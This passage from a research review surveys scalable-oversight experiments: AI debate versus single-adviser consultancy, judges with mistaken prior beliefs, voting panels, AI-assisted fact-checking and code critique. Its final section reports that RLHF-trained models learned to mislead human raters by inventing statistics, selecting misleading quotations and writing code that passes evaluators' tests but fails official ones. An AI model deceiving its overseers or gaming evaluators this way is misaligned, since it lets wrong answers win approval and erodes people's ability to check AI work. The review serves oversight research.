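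*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Valentine, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger models and prompted them more carefully. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael says that people judged more accurately after debate than after consultancy, as they had with human debaters. He adds that they were reasonably well calibrated, or at least not overconfident. This confirms the earlier result with a different kind of debater, and supports the view that GPT-4 had failed to show a benefit because it argued badly.

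Michael's main caveat is that the human experiments covered only one domain. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tried questions without a hidden text, using AI judges, and debate didn't reliably help. In their summary of earlier work, Carro and colleagues mention no hidden-text experiment with human judges after Khan and colleagues'. Their own 2026 experiments hid no text, and debate still improved people's verdicts. But they were testing whether people can overcome a mistaken prior belief, which is a different difficulty from not having read a story.

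### Why the results differ

The studies with human debaters differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute the change in results to one of them.

| | One-turn study (2022) | Two-turn study (2022) | New York University study (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | up to 5 minutes per judgement | none |
| Length of the exchange | one argument each | argument and rebuttal | 2.7 rounds on average |
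| Judge can question the debaters | no | no | yes |
| Quotations from the story | yes | yes | yes |
| Debaters | freelance writers | freelance writers | mostly competitive debaters |
| Comparison | story alone, or story with both sides' quotations | story with both sides' quotations | a single adviser |

The last row shows that the results don't contradict each other, because the studies tested different things. The question in 2022 was whether written arguments help a judge who already has the story and both sides' quotations, while in 2023 it was whether two opposing advisers are better than one. In every study, most of the help to judges might come from seeing both sides' quotations.

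There is some evidence against this. Consultants in the 2023 study quoted more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), and their judges still did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claims carry weight even without a quotation, because an opponent was free to refute them. But a consultant's quotations are all chosen by one side, so having more of them doesn't make up for the lack of an opponent's quotations. An experiment could settle this by hiding the story and showing some judges the two debaters' quotations without any arguments. Parrish and colleagues included that condition in the pilot for their two-turn study, but they used the pilot to choose judges and set a time limit. Their main comparison covers only judges who could open the story.

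Debate length is a weaker explanation than it seems. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) found that AI judges were as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, even though debaters cannot rebut each other in a single turn. Human judges might differ. In the 2023 study, a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong ended after one round, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the correctly judged debates were just as short.

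Letting judges ask questions can't be enough either, since both the physics judges and the people who judged GPT-4 could do so. In 2022, judges had verified quotations, and these improved accuracy but the arguments did not.

There is better evidence that the debaters' skill matters. In the 2023 study, debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, although the rules and the hidden text stayed the same. The advantage returned when Khan and colleagues used better model debaters. Part of the change with GPT-4, however, came from judges doing better in consultancy because the adviser lied badly. The drop in debate accuracy, from 84% to 78%, was not statistically significant by itself.

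Access to the story probably matters too. Judges who can read it need the debaters less, and reading the arguments leaves them less time for the text. But without arguments, judges in the two-turn study were wrong or undecided about a quarter of the time, so arguments could have helped. In that study's pilot, judges answered first without the story and then with it, but the pilot was meant to prepare the main experiment, not to measure the effect of access.

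### A gap in information and a gap in ability

In hidden-text experiments, the debaters have read a text that the judge hasn't. Quoting a passage can remove their advantage on what it covers, because the judge has then read it too.

The ice cube problem involves a gap in ability. The judge already has all the information, so the debaters have nothing to quote. The water level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. A judge could read that explanation and a fluent argument that the level falls, and still be unable to tell which is right.

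In practice the distinction isn't quite this clean. Michael and colleagues used only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so their judges had to combine several pieces of evidence and draw an inference, though one that an ordinary reader of the story could make. They say that they tested only a limited kind of expertise, and that the result may not carry over to differences in skill at reasoning or persuasion.

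Some real supervision resembles the hidden-text setting. For example, a person might ask an AI system what a huge archive contains because checking for themselves would take months they don't have. The 2023 result is encouraging for cases like this, especially since the judges needed to see so little of the story. It is much weaker evidence about cases where the judge could read all of a mathematical proof or safety analysis and still not be able to tell whether it was right.

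The physics debates and the 2023 debates were held to different standards of success, so together they don't show that debate works for gaps in information and fails for gaps in ability. The physics debates had to reach 90% accuracy, which the 2023 debates, at 84%, would also have missed. The 2023 debates only had to beat consultancy. The physics debates might have managed that too, but Barnes and Christiano had abandoned their comparison with a single explanation. The obvious next experiment is to run debates and consultancies on problems like the ice cube, with the same judges and debaters for both.

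### What this settles about human judges

These experiments bear most directly on whether good judges can be told apart from bad ones. In the one-turn study, workers who were accurate in one condition tended to be accurate in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. In the 2023 study, each judge in the top half was right in at least 90% of the human debates, and the best two made no mistakes in 36 debates between them. Some of this is luck, since the researchers identified these judges by their results. In the two-turn study, the researchers chose judges using pilot results, but this requires an answer key, which Irving and Askell had hoped to do without.

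These experiments leave the first question, how well a person picked at random would judge, mostly open because every group of judges was selected. The Mechanical Turk workers had to score above 90% on a reading test, and about 150 of the 400 people who took it failed. The 32 freelancers were chosen from 144 applicants, and the pilot then removed half of the 32. Barnes and Christiano screened their online judges for critical reasoning. The New York University judges were mostly competitive debaters who also practised lying in the same format, so they may have been unusually good at recognising lies.

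The one-turn study provides a little evidence on training. Its workers, who learned after each question whether they had been right, improved by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, though Parrish and colleagues note that they may simply have got used to the format. Michael and colleagues propose an easy rule change, making judges wait for another round after the first one or after a change of mind, but they didn't test it. The physics experiments suggest that restrictions on the debaters can block particular tricks, but they don't show how much the restrictions improve accuracy.

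The experiments give only hints about which questions people judge well. In the two-turn study, both sides often had a reasonable case when a question asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, but the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for those questions. None of the experiments tested the same judges in more than one domain, so they don't show whether the ability to judge transfers. They also provide almost no evidence about groups. Three workers judged each question in the one-turn study, and a majority vote gave the same ranking of the three conditions, but the workers never discussed a question with one another.

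## Experiments on judges' prior beliefs and on panels of judges

Judges in hidden-text experiments usually have no opinion about the answer before the debate starts, but many people already have opinions about vaccines or nuclear fusion. A debate on such topics has to correct judges who begin wrong without misleading those who begin right, and average accuracy doesn't measure these two effects separately. Suppose 60 of 100 judges begin right. Accuracy rises to 70% if the debate corrects 10 of the others and misleads nobody, but also if it corrects 30 and misleads 20. The judges in the second case are much easier to talk out of a true belief, which makes them more vulnerable to a dishonest debater.

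Trained debaters might also learn what their judges already believe and argue accordingly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let language models choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described persona, even when they had favoured the other side beforehand.

### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

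Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether claims from a set of 121 were true or false. A strong supporter of masks might wrongly reject one of the true claims, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

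GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played both debaters and the consultant. It could cite web sources, including unreliable ones that supported false claims. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions in both debate and consultancy. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session.

Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

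Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 percentage points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). But debate helped both groups about equally, taking mainstream judges from 64.2% to 71.1% and sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, which uses a single adviser. Mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Even this difference may be due to chance, since a test of whether the effect of belief depended on the format gave p = 0.13.

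The two groups also began almost equally accurate. A judge's general view of the pandemic barely predicted whether they would be right about a particular claim, so the experiment is a weaker test of overcoming mistaken beliefs than the recruitment suggests.

Consultancy results depended on which side the adviser was assigned to defend. Based on the published counts, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the correct answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. About half of the judges who started with the correct answer abandoned it when the adviser argued against it. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, consultancy would have matched debate with an adviser that was right about 70% of the time. This matters for ordinary use, where the system picks its own answer.

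The researchers did not randomly assign judges to formats. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were only slightly more accurate at the start, so they probably knew only slightly more about COVID-19, but they had more practice and had been selected for a relevant skill. The 10-point advantage for debate is therefore probably an overestimate. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the New York University study debates mostly came before consultancies, and judges still did better in debates.

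#### AI judges with personas

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o role-play each human judge, using that person's age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19, and judge the claims. With these personas, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges.

The personas made the AI judges more accurate but did not make them good imitations of people. After debates, the AI judges with personas agreed with the human verdicts 66% of the time. Given the accuracy of each group, they would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human verdicts slightly more often, at 68%. These results are discouraging for the debate safety case's plan to let a model simulate human judges during training.

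An AI judge may also have learned about COVID-19 from its training data. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where the judge couldn't know the answer in advance, human judges did better than AI judges in every format.

### Ten scientific topics

Carro and colleagues wanted questions that had a definite answer but that about half of ordinary people would initially get wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers, exoplanets and images of black holes. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, such as that supersonic aircraft exist and that they don't. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and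 concluded that such flights weren't viable.

Participants first chose between the general statements, and this choice showed whether their general belief was correct or mistaken. Next they chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read a three-round debate, with at most 100 words per turn, or questioned a single adviser (a consultancy). Afterwards they chose again. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

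Here the general belief did matter. Among people who answered a specific question, read a debate, and then answered the question again, 61.7% of those with the correct general belief were right the first time, compared with 20.0% of those with the mistaken belief.

The paper reports 507 participants, though the groups in its results add up to 493. The percentages show how often judges were right at each stage.

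| What judges did | Judges | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The questions are simple in structure, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. No domain experts checked the statements. At least one label is arguable. The statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs is labeled true, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

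### Does debate beat a single adviser?

The main finding is that debate improved accuracy but consultancy did not. In the debate group, correct answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, a statistically significant increase after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, they fell from 41 to 39 out of 80.

These results compare each group with its own starting point. One group's change can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the difference between the two changes could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test between debate and consultancy for human judges. By a simple calculation from their counts, the final accuracy of debate judges was 8.9 points higher than that of consultancy judges, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +24 (p ≈ 0.24), so the final accuracies don't differ reliably.

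A change within a group is weaker evidence than a difference between groups because something other than the debate may have caused the change. The debate judges began at 41%, and guessing again at random would have raised them to about 50%. A comparison group guards against this problem when the groups start out alike, but the consultancy judges began 10 points higher, partly because only 40% of them held the mistaken general belief, compared with 49% of the debate judges.

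The result favours debate if we compare the changes in the two groups' scores instead of their final scores. The debate judges improved by 19 points more than the consultancy judges, with an interval from about 2 to 36. But if the debate judges' scores started low by chance, this comparison counts any recovery as a benefit of debate.

Members of the two discussion groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before talking to anyone, so their verdicts can be combined with the debate group's. The combined 324 judges went from 48.5% right to 58.6%. This improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 10 points is a better estimate of it than the headline 16. Debate's lead over consultancy is still uncertain, at about 10 points with an interval from −2 to +22, because only 80 people judged consultancies.

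#### Protecting judges who were already right

There is stronger evidence for a narrower claim. The table shows how many judges changed their answers, with the three debate groups combined.

| | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

A single adviser corrected mistaken judges about as often as a debate did, but misled far more of the judges who had initially been right. The second difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance (p < 0.001), although nobody specified this comparison in advance.

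Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern. Among judges who started with the right answer but with confidence below 40, 12% switched to the wrong answer after debate and 41% after consultancy. Among those with confidence above 70, 13% switched after debate and 27% after consultancy. Switches from wrong to right didn't differ significantly in rate between the two formats at any level of confidence.

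A likely reason is that the other side in a debate supplies the objections to a wrong answer. Debate's clearest benefit in these two studies is therefore limiting the harm from persuasive wrong arguments, which is somewhat different from correcting people's mistaken beliefs.

Debate still does some harm. If it always misled 16% of the judges who began right and corrected 35% of those who began wrong, it would lower the accuracy of any group in which more than about 69% began right. The rates surely vary with the question, and people may be harder to mislead on questions that most of them get right. But the calculation is a reason not to assume that debate would help judges who already do well.

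In absolute terms, 57.6% is a poor result on a choice between two answers, especially since an ordinary web search could often have settled the questions. Judges with the mistaken general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than guessing. Their errors were also systematic, since they came from a shared misconception.

### Confidence and related questions

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

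Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Among debate and deliberation judges, keeping only verdicts with confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the cutoff to 85 gave 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. Developers could discard unsure verdicts, but even at the higher cutoff, a quarter of the remaining verdicts were wrong. Judges who began unsure seemed to gain about four points more from debate than judges who began confident, but the difference was not statistically significant.

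The COVID-19 results are similar. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. A judge who stated 70% confidence after every debate would have scored about 0.21, so the debate judges were still overconfident.

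Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to a related question. After reading the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the related question was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate.

They take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for judges who answered the question under debate. But with groups this small, the true difference could be around 14 points in either direction. The 58.4% was also not reliably better than guessing, and the before and after figures come from different questions, so one set might have been easier.

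Transfer was also unusually easy here. The researchers required debaters to argue from the general statement, so the honest side in the supersonic debate would say outright that Concorde carried passengers. A judge who believed this knew most of what they needed to answer the question about the crash. Transfer would be more impressive if judges learned to spot a type of bad argument and then recognised it in an unrelated topic.

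### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight AI judges. Without any assigned belief, the five commercial models already chose the right statement 85–93% of the time, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved significantly after debate, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of significance. It also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

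The three small open models all got worse. Gemma-3-4B dropped the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the decline came from a preference for whichever argument appeared first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such preference.

The researchers imitated people who start with mistaken views by instructing models to hold a false general belief. Debate then raised overall accuracy significantly for GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%. Overall accuracy barely changed for the other three commercial models, sometimes because gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, rose from 86% to 99% when its assigned belief was true and fell from 17% to 6% when it was false. Among the small open models, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell significantly, from 63.1% to 43.8%.

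It is hard to tell what this shows about belief. The instructions told the model to answer from the assigned perspective but also allowed it to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that stuck to a false claim may only have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, but the results vary too much by model to support such a general claim.

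One possible explanation is that debate helps only when the debaters know something useful that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found no benefit from debate on code and logic tasks when the model criticising an answer was no better than the judge at recognising right answers. On these scientific topics, people plausibly had much more to learn from the debaters than the commercial models did.

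### What voting and discussion add

Carro and colleagues combined 216 verdicts from the three debate groups into 72 panels of three after the fact, rather than recruiting people to vote in panels. The members of each panel had all read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes in proportion to the judges' confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

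Most of this gain came from the debate. If three independent judges are each right 48.5% of the time, their majority is right slightly less often, and if they are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority is right about 63% of the time. The panels' accuracy almost exactly matched these figures. After a debate, a simple vote was therefore about four points more accurate than a single judge. Weighting votes by confidence added about three more points, or two more correct panels out of 72. The panels reuse verdicts from the individual results, so they don't confirm those results independently.

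Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In small groups, people chatted for three to ten minutes under a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other participants unknowingly talked with two AI models, one assigned to each side. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

In panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave in 54% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Outvoted judges seemed to give in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference was not significant.

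#### Whether the panels were diverse enough

The theoretical case for juries depends on members making different errors. Nobody chose the human panels with this in mind, or compared diverse panels with uniform ones. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time when at least two of the three members held the correct general belief, but only 41.7% of the time when at least two held the mistaken one. This agrees with the jury calculation for shared errors, but it doesn't show whether people can be found whose errors don't overlap.

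The AI experiments compared mixed panels with uniform ones only when the judges discussed the case. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels varied both the models and their demographic personas, so either could explain the result. They were also more accurate than the uniform panels before discussion. The jury theorem assumes that judges vote independently, which the mixed panels never did.

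All of these panels judged debaters that didn't know the judges' beliefs, so the results don't show whether a diverse jury would stay reliable against debaters trained to beat it.

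## Studies of people rating AI answers, alone, with help and after training

Most people who rate AI systems read a single answer rather than a debate and decide how good it is, sometimes with help from a search engine or an AI assistant.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 online workers to judge whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's language model, had given to users. The workers could search the web but had no particular skill in fact-checking, and they were right 75.1% of the time. An AI system that Jain and colleagues had trained to search the web and rate the same sentences was right 87.7% of the time.

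"Right" here means agreeing with an answer key supplied by more careful human raters. This kind of measurement can't detect a misconception that careful and ordinary raters share.

### Why agreement between raters is not accuracy

Each sentence received about five ratings, and taking the most common one raised accuracy only to 80.6%. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of one another, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Some of the gap may be due to ties being counted as "inaccurate", but most of it probably arises because raters tended to get the same sentences wrong.

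Agreement between raters is not a reliable substitute for an answer key. Two raters who are each right on 60% of questions with two possible answers will agree on all of them if they always make the same mistakes, while two who are each right on 80% will agree on only 68% if their errors are independent.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely raters agreed with one another and with the truth on a difficult task. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether each Python program was correct. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, but only 0.49 with the truth. If two raters' verdicts had only the truth in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.24 (0.49 squared). Much of their agreement must therefore have come from something else.

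A pilot by Wen and colleagues suggests why raters can agree on a wrong verdict. The students tested each program on two or three simple inputs and avoided large numbers and long strings. A program that failed only on large inputs would have passed everyone's tests, and they would all have judged it correct.

### People who can question a model

People might do better if they could question an AI system about the problem. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a design called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experimenter uses the experts' answers only to score the results.

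The participants answered four-option questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialised knowledge. The others came from QuALITY and were about long stories, with a five-minute limit that didn't leave enough time to read the story. Participants could chat with the model as they liked.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
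| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model scored much higher than either they or the model did alone. They had found ways to check its answers, and had learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic. For the stories, they asked it for quotations and looked them up. For the exam questions, they asked it separately whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies.

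These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each but excluded the best one, who did better alone than the model on both tasks. The design requires people who know less than the model, but excluding the strongest participants also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody could provide in real supervision. They were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

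#### A simpler explanation

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On the exam questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter (participants sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 when the answer was wrong), and accuracy was highest when participants didn't consult the model at all. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

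Short conversations are weak evidence by themselves, because hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes under almost any explanation. But arithmetic also supports Recchia and colleagues. A person who scores 57.2% on four-option questions might know the answer to about 43% of them and guess on the rest. If, instead of guessing, that person accepted the answers of a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they would score about 75.6%, close to the actual score of 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know and that the model does equally well on questions they find hard, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it shows that people could get this result without any skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

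This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Once a model is more accurate than people on the questions they feel sure about, ignoring it on those questions lowers their scores.

The explanation doesn't work for the stories, where participants knew nothing in advance. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the stories. The model helped mainly by leading people to passages they could read for themselves, much as verified quotations did in the debate experiments.

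### When the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with questions on which lay people could do little better than guess. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the model's answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

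In the first experiment, 192 people gave their own estimate, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. But someone who accepted the model's original answer every time would have scored 75%, which was significantly better (p = 0.007).

Participants made mistakes through both over-reliance (accepting the model's answer when it was wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting its answer when it was right). Recchia and colleagues gave each person one question that the model had originally got wrong and three that it had got right. Participants avoided 72 of the model's 192 errors and accepted the other 120. The overall accuracy implies that they also ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its original answers.

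In 20 of the 72 successes, the participants' judgement mattered little because the model's replies supported the right answer during the conversation. But in 40 others, participants either noticed contradictions in the model's replies or combined several of them to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a system that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

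Before the conversation, half of the participants read arguments the model had written for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison.

#### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions for at least $17.50 each. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final estimate. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

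The suggested research questions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% of the time for those who didn't. The spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +1 percentage points for the effect, so a large benefit on these 48 questions is unlikely. Poor suggestions may explain this. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

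More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant said the AI had to be right because nothing in the research had disputed its answer.

That reasoning is sometimes rational. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and a search would expose half of its errors. A search that finds nothing wrong should then raise confidence from 75% to about 86%, even when the answer is wrong and the search missed the error. But searches that expose errors should lower confidence by more, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall. In fact it rose, so either people misread what they found or the sources available to them were misleading on these questions.

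The model got only 12 questions wrong, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. A direct test of confirmation bias would have some people do the same research before they see the model's answer.

In both experiments, participants recorded their own estimate before seeing any AI output. Jain and colleagues review earlier research which found that this can reduce over-reliance, but it didn't prevent over-reliance here.

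Recchia and colleagues suggest that experimenters consider comparing oversight methods with a different baseline, a consultancy in which the model picks which answer to defend. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten this baseline with a leading model as the adviser. Their own two interventions were simple, and they caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods, such as debate over several rounds.

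### Help that points out flaws

An AI system can help people judge an answer by pointing out what is wrong with it. The idea is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of short texts. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

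People given a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. They also found 50% more of the flaws that other people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. But they took about as many flaws directly from the model as unaided people found in total. This implies that people with help found fewer flaws themselves, either because they relied on the model or because it had already listed what they would have noticed.

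Even large models seemed able to detect that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw in their critiques. Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that this gap between detecting and describing flaws closes as models get larger.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models, known as CriticGPT, to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless", though most of that data was unrelated to code. One can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many items the models examined, but the findings confirm that raters' mistakes get into training data.

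The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a person who would otherwise have been right. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. But counting bugs doesn't show how often the final verdict on a program was right, which is what matters for training.

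#### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, warns that help can be too persuasive. A rater who receives a convincing explanation with the answer may always defer to the assistant, which removes the benefit of involving a person. Preventing this is difficult because measures that make people more sceptical can also make them reject good advice. Jain and colleagues cite research finding that giving people explanations for and against an answer reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

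Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of help in their fact-checking experiments. People relied too heavily on the assistant when it showed its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing only search results and relevant quotations worked better, because it helped raters when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

They also divided the work between people and the AI system. The AI system rated each sentence 50 times, and they used the share of identical ratings to measure its confidence. People rated only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI system was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and the majority rating from unaided people was right on 71.3%. Combining the two sets of ratings gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI system alone. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and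 quotations.

People can improve on an AI system that is better than they are overall if someone can identify the cases where it is worse. The system's confidence identifies only some of them. The published figures imply that slightly more than half of its errors were on sentences where it was confident, which nobody would have checked. If a system were confidently wrong more often, more of its errors would go unchecked.

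The benefit of help also changed over time, which a single-session experiment would have missed. As raters gained practice, search results and quotations stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made their ratings worse.

Errors were common in all of these experiments, which probably kept people alert. UK AISI's open problems include the case of an auditor who must stay attentive enough to catch a rare bad action when nearly all the AI actions they see are harmless.

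### What happens after training for approval

The experiments so far measured judges against systems that nobody had trained on the flaws in those judges' verdicts. Wen and colleagues compared people's verdicts on a model's answers before and after RLHF. The models answered two-option questions about QuALITY stories or wrote Python programs, and the researchers trained them with three different rewards:

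- For stories, a reward model that imitated the verdicts of human judges in an earlier experiment.
- For stories, a reward model based on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.
- For programs, a reward for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the way the students checked programs.

The researchers then tested the models on people. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers about stories and had three minutes and access to the text. The ten students judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

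| | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitated judges | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the answers more accurate, but it raised the share that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than guessing.

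The trained models were better at defending wrong answers convincingly. On the stories, they invented statistics or picked misleading quotations, and their arguments were less often self-contradictory. Their programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests the students wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but typically failed the evaluator's first test.

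Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Depending on the reward, 71% to 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after training, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less.

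#### A challenge to the result

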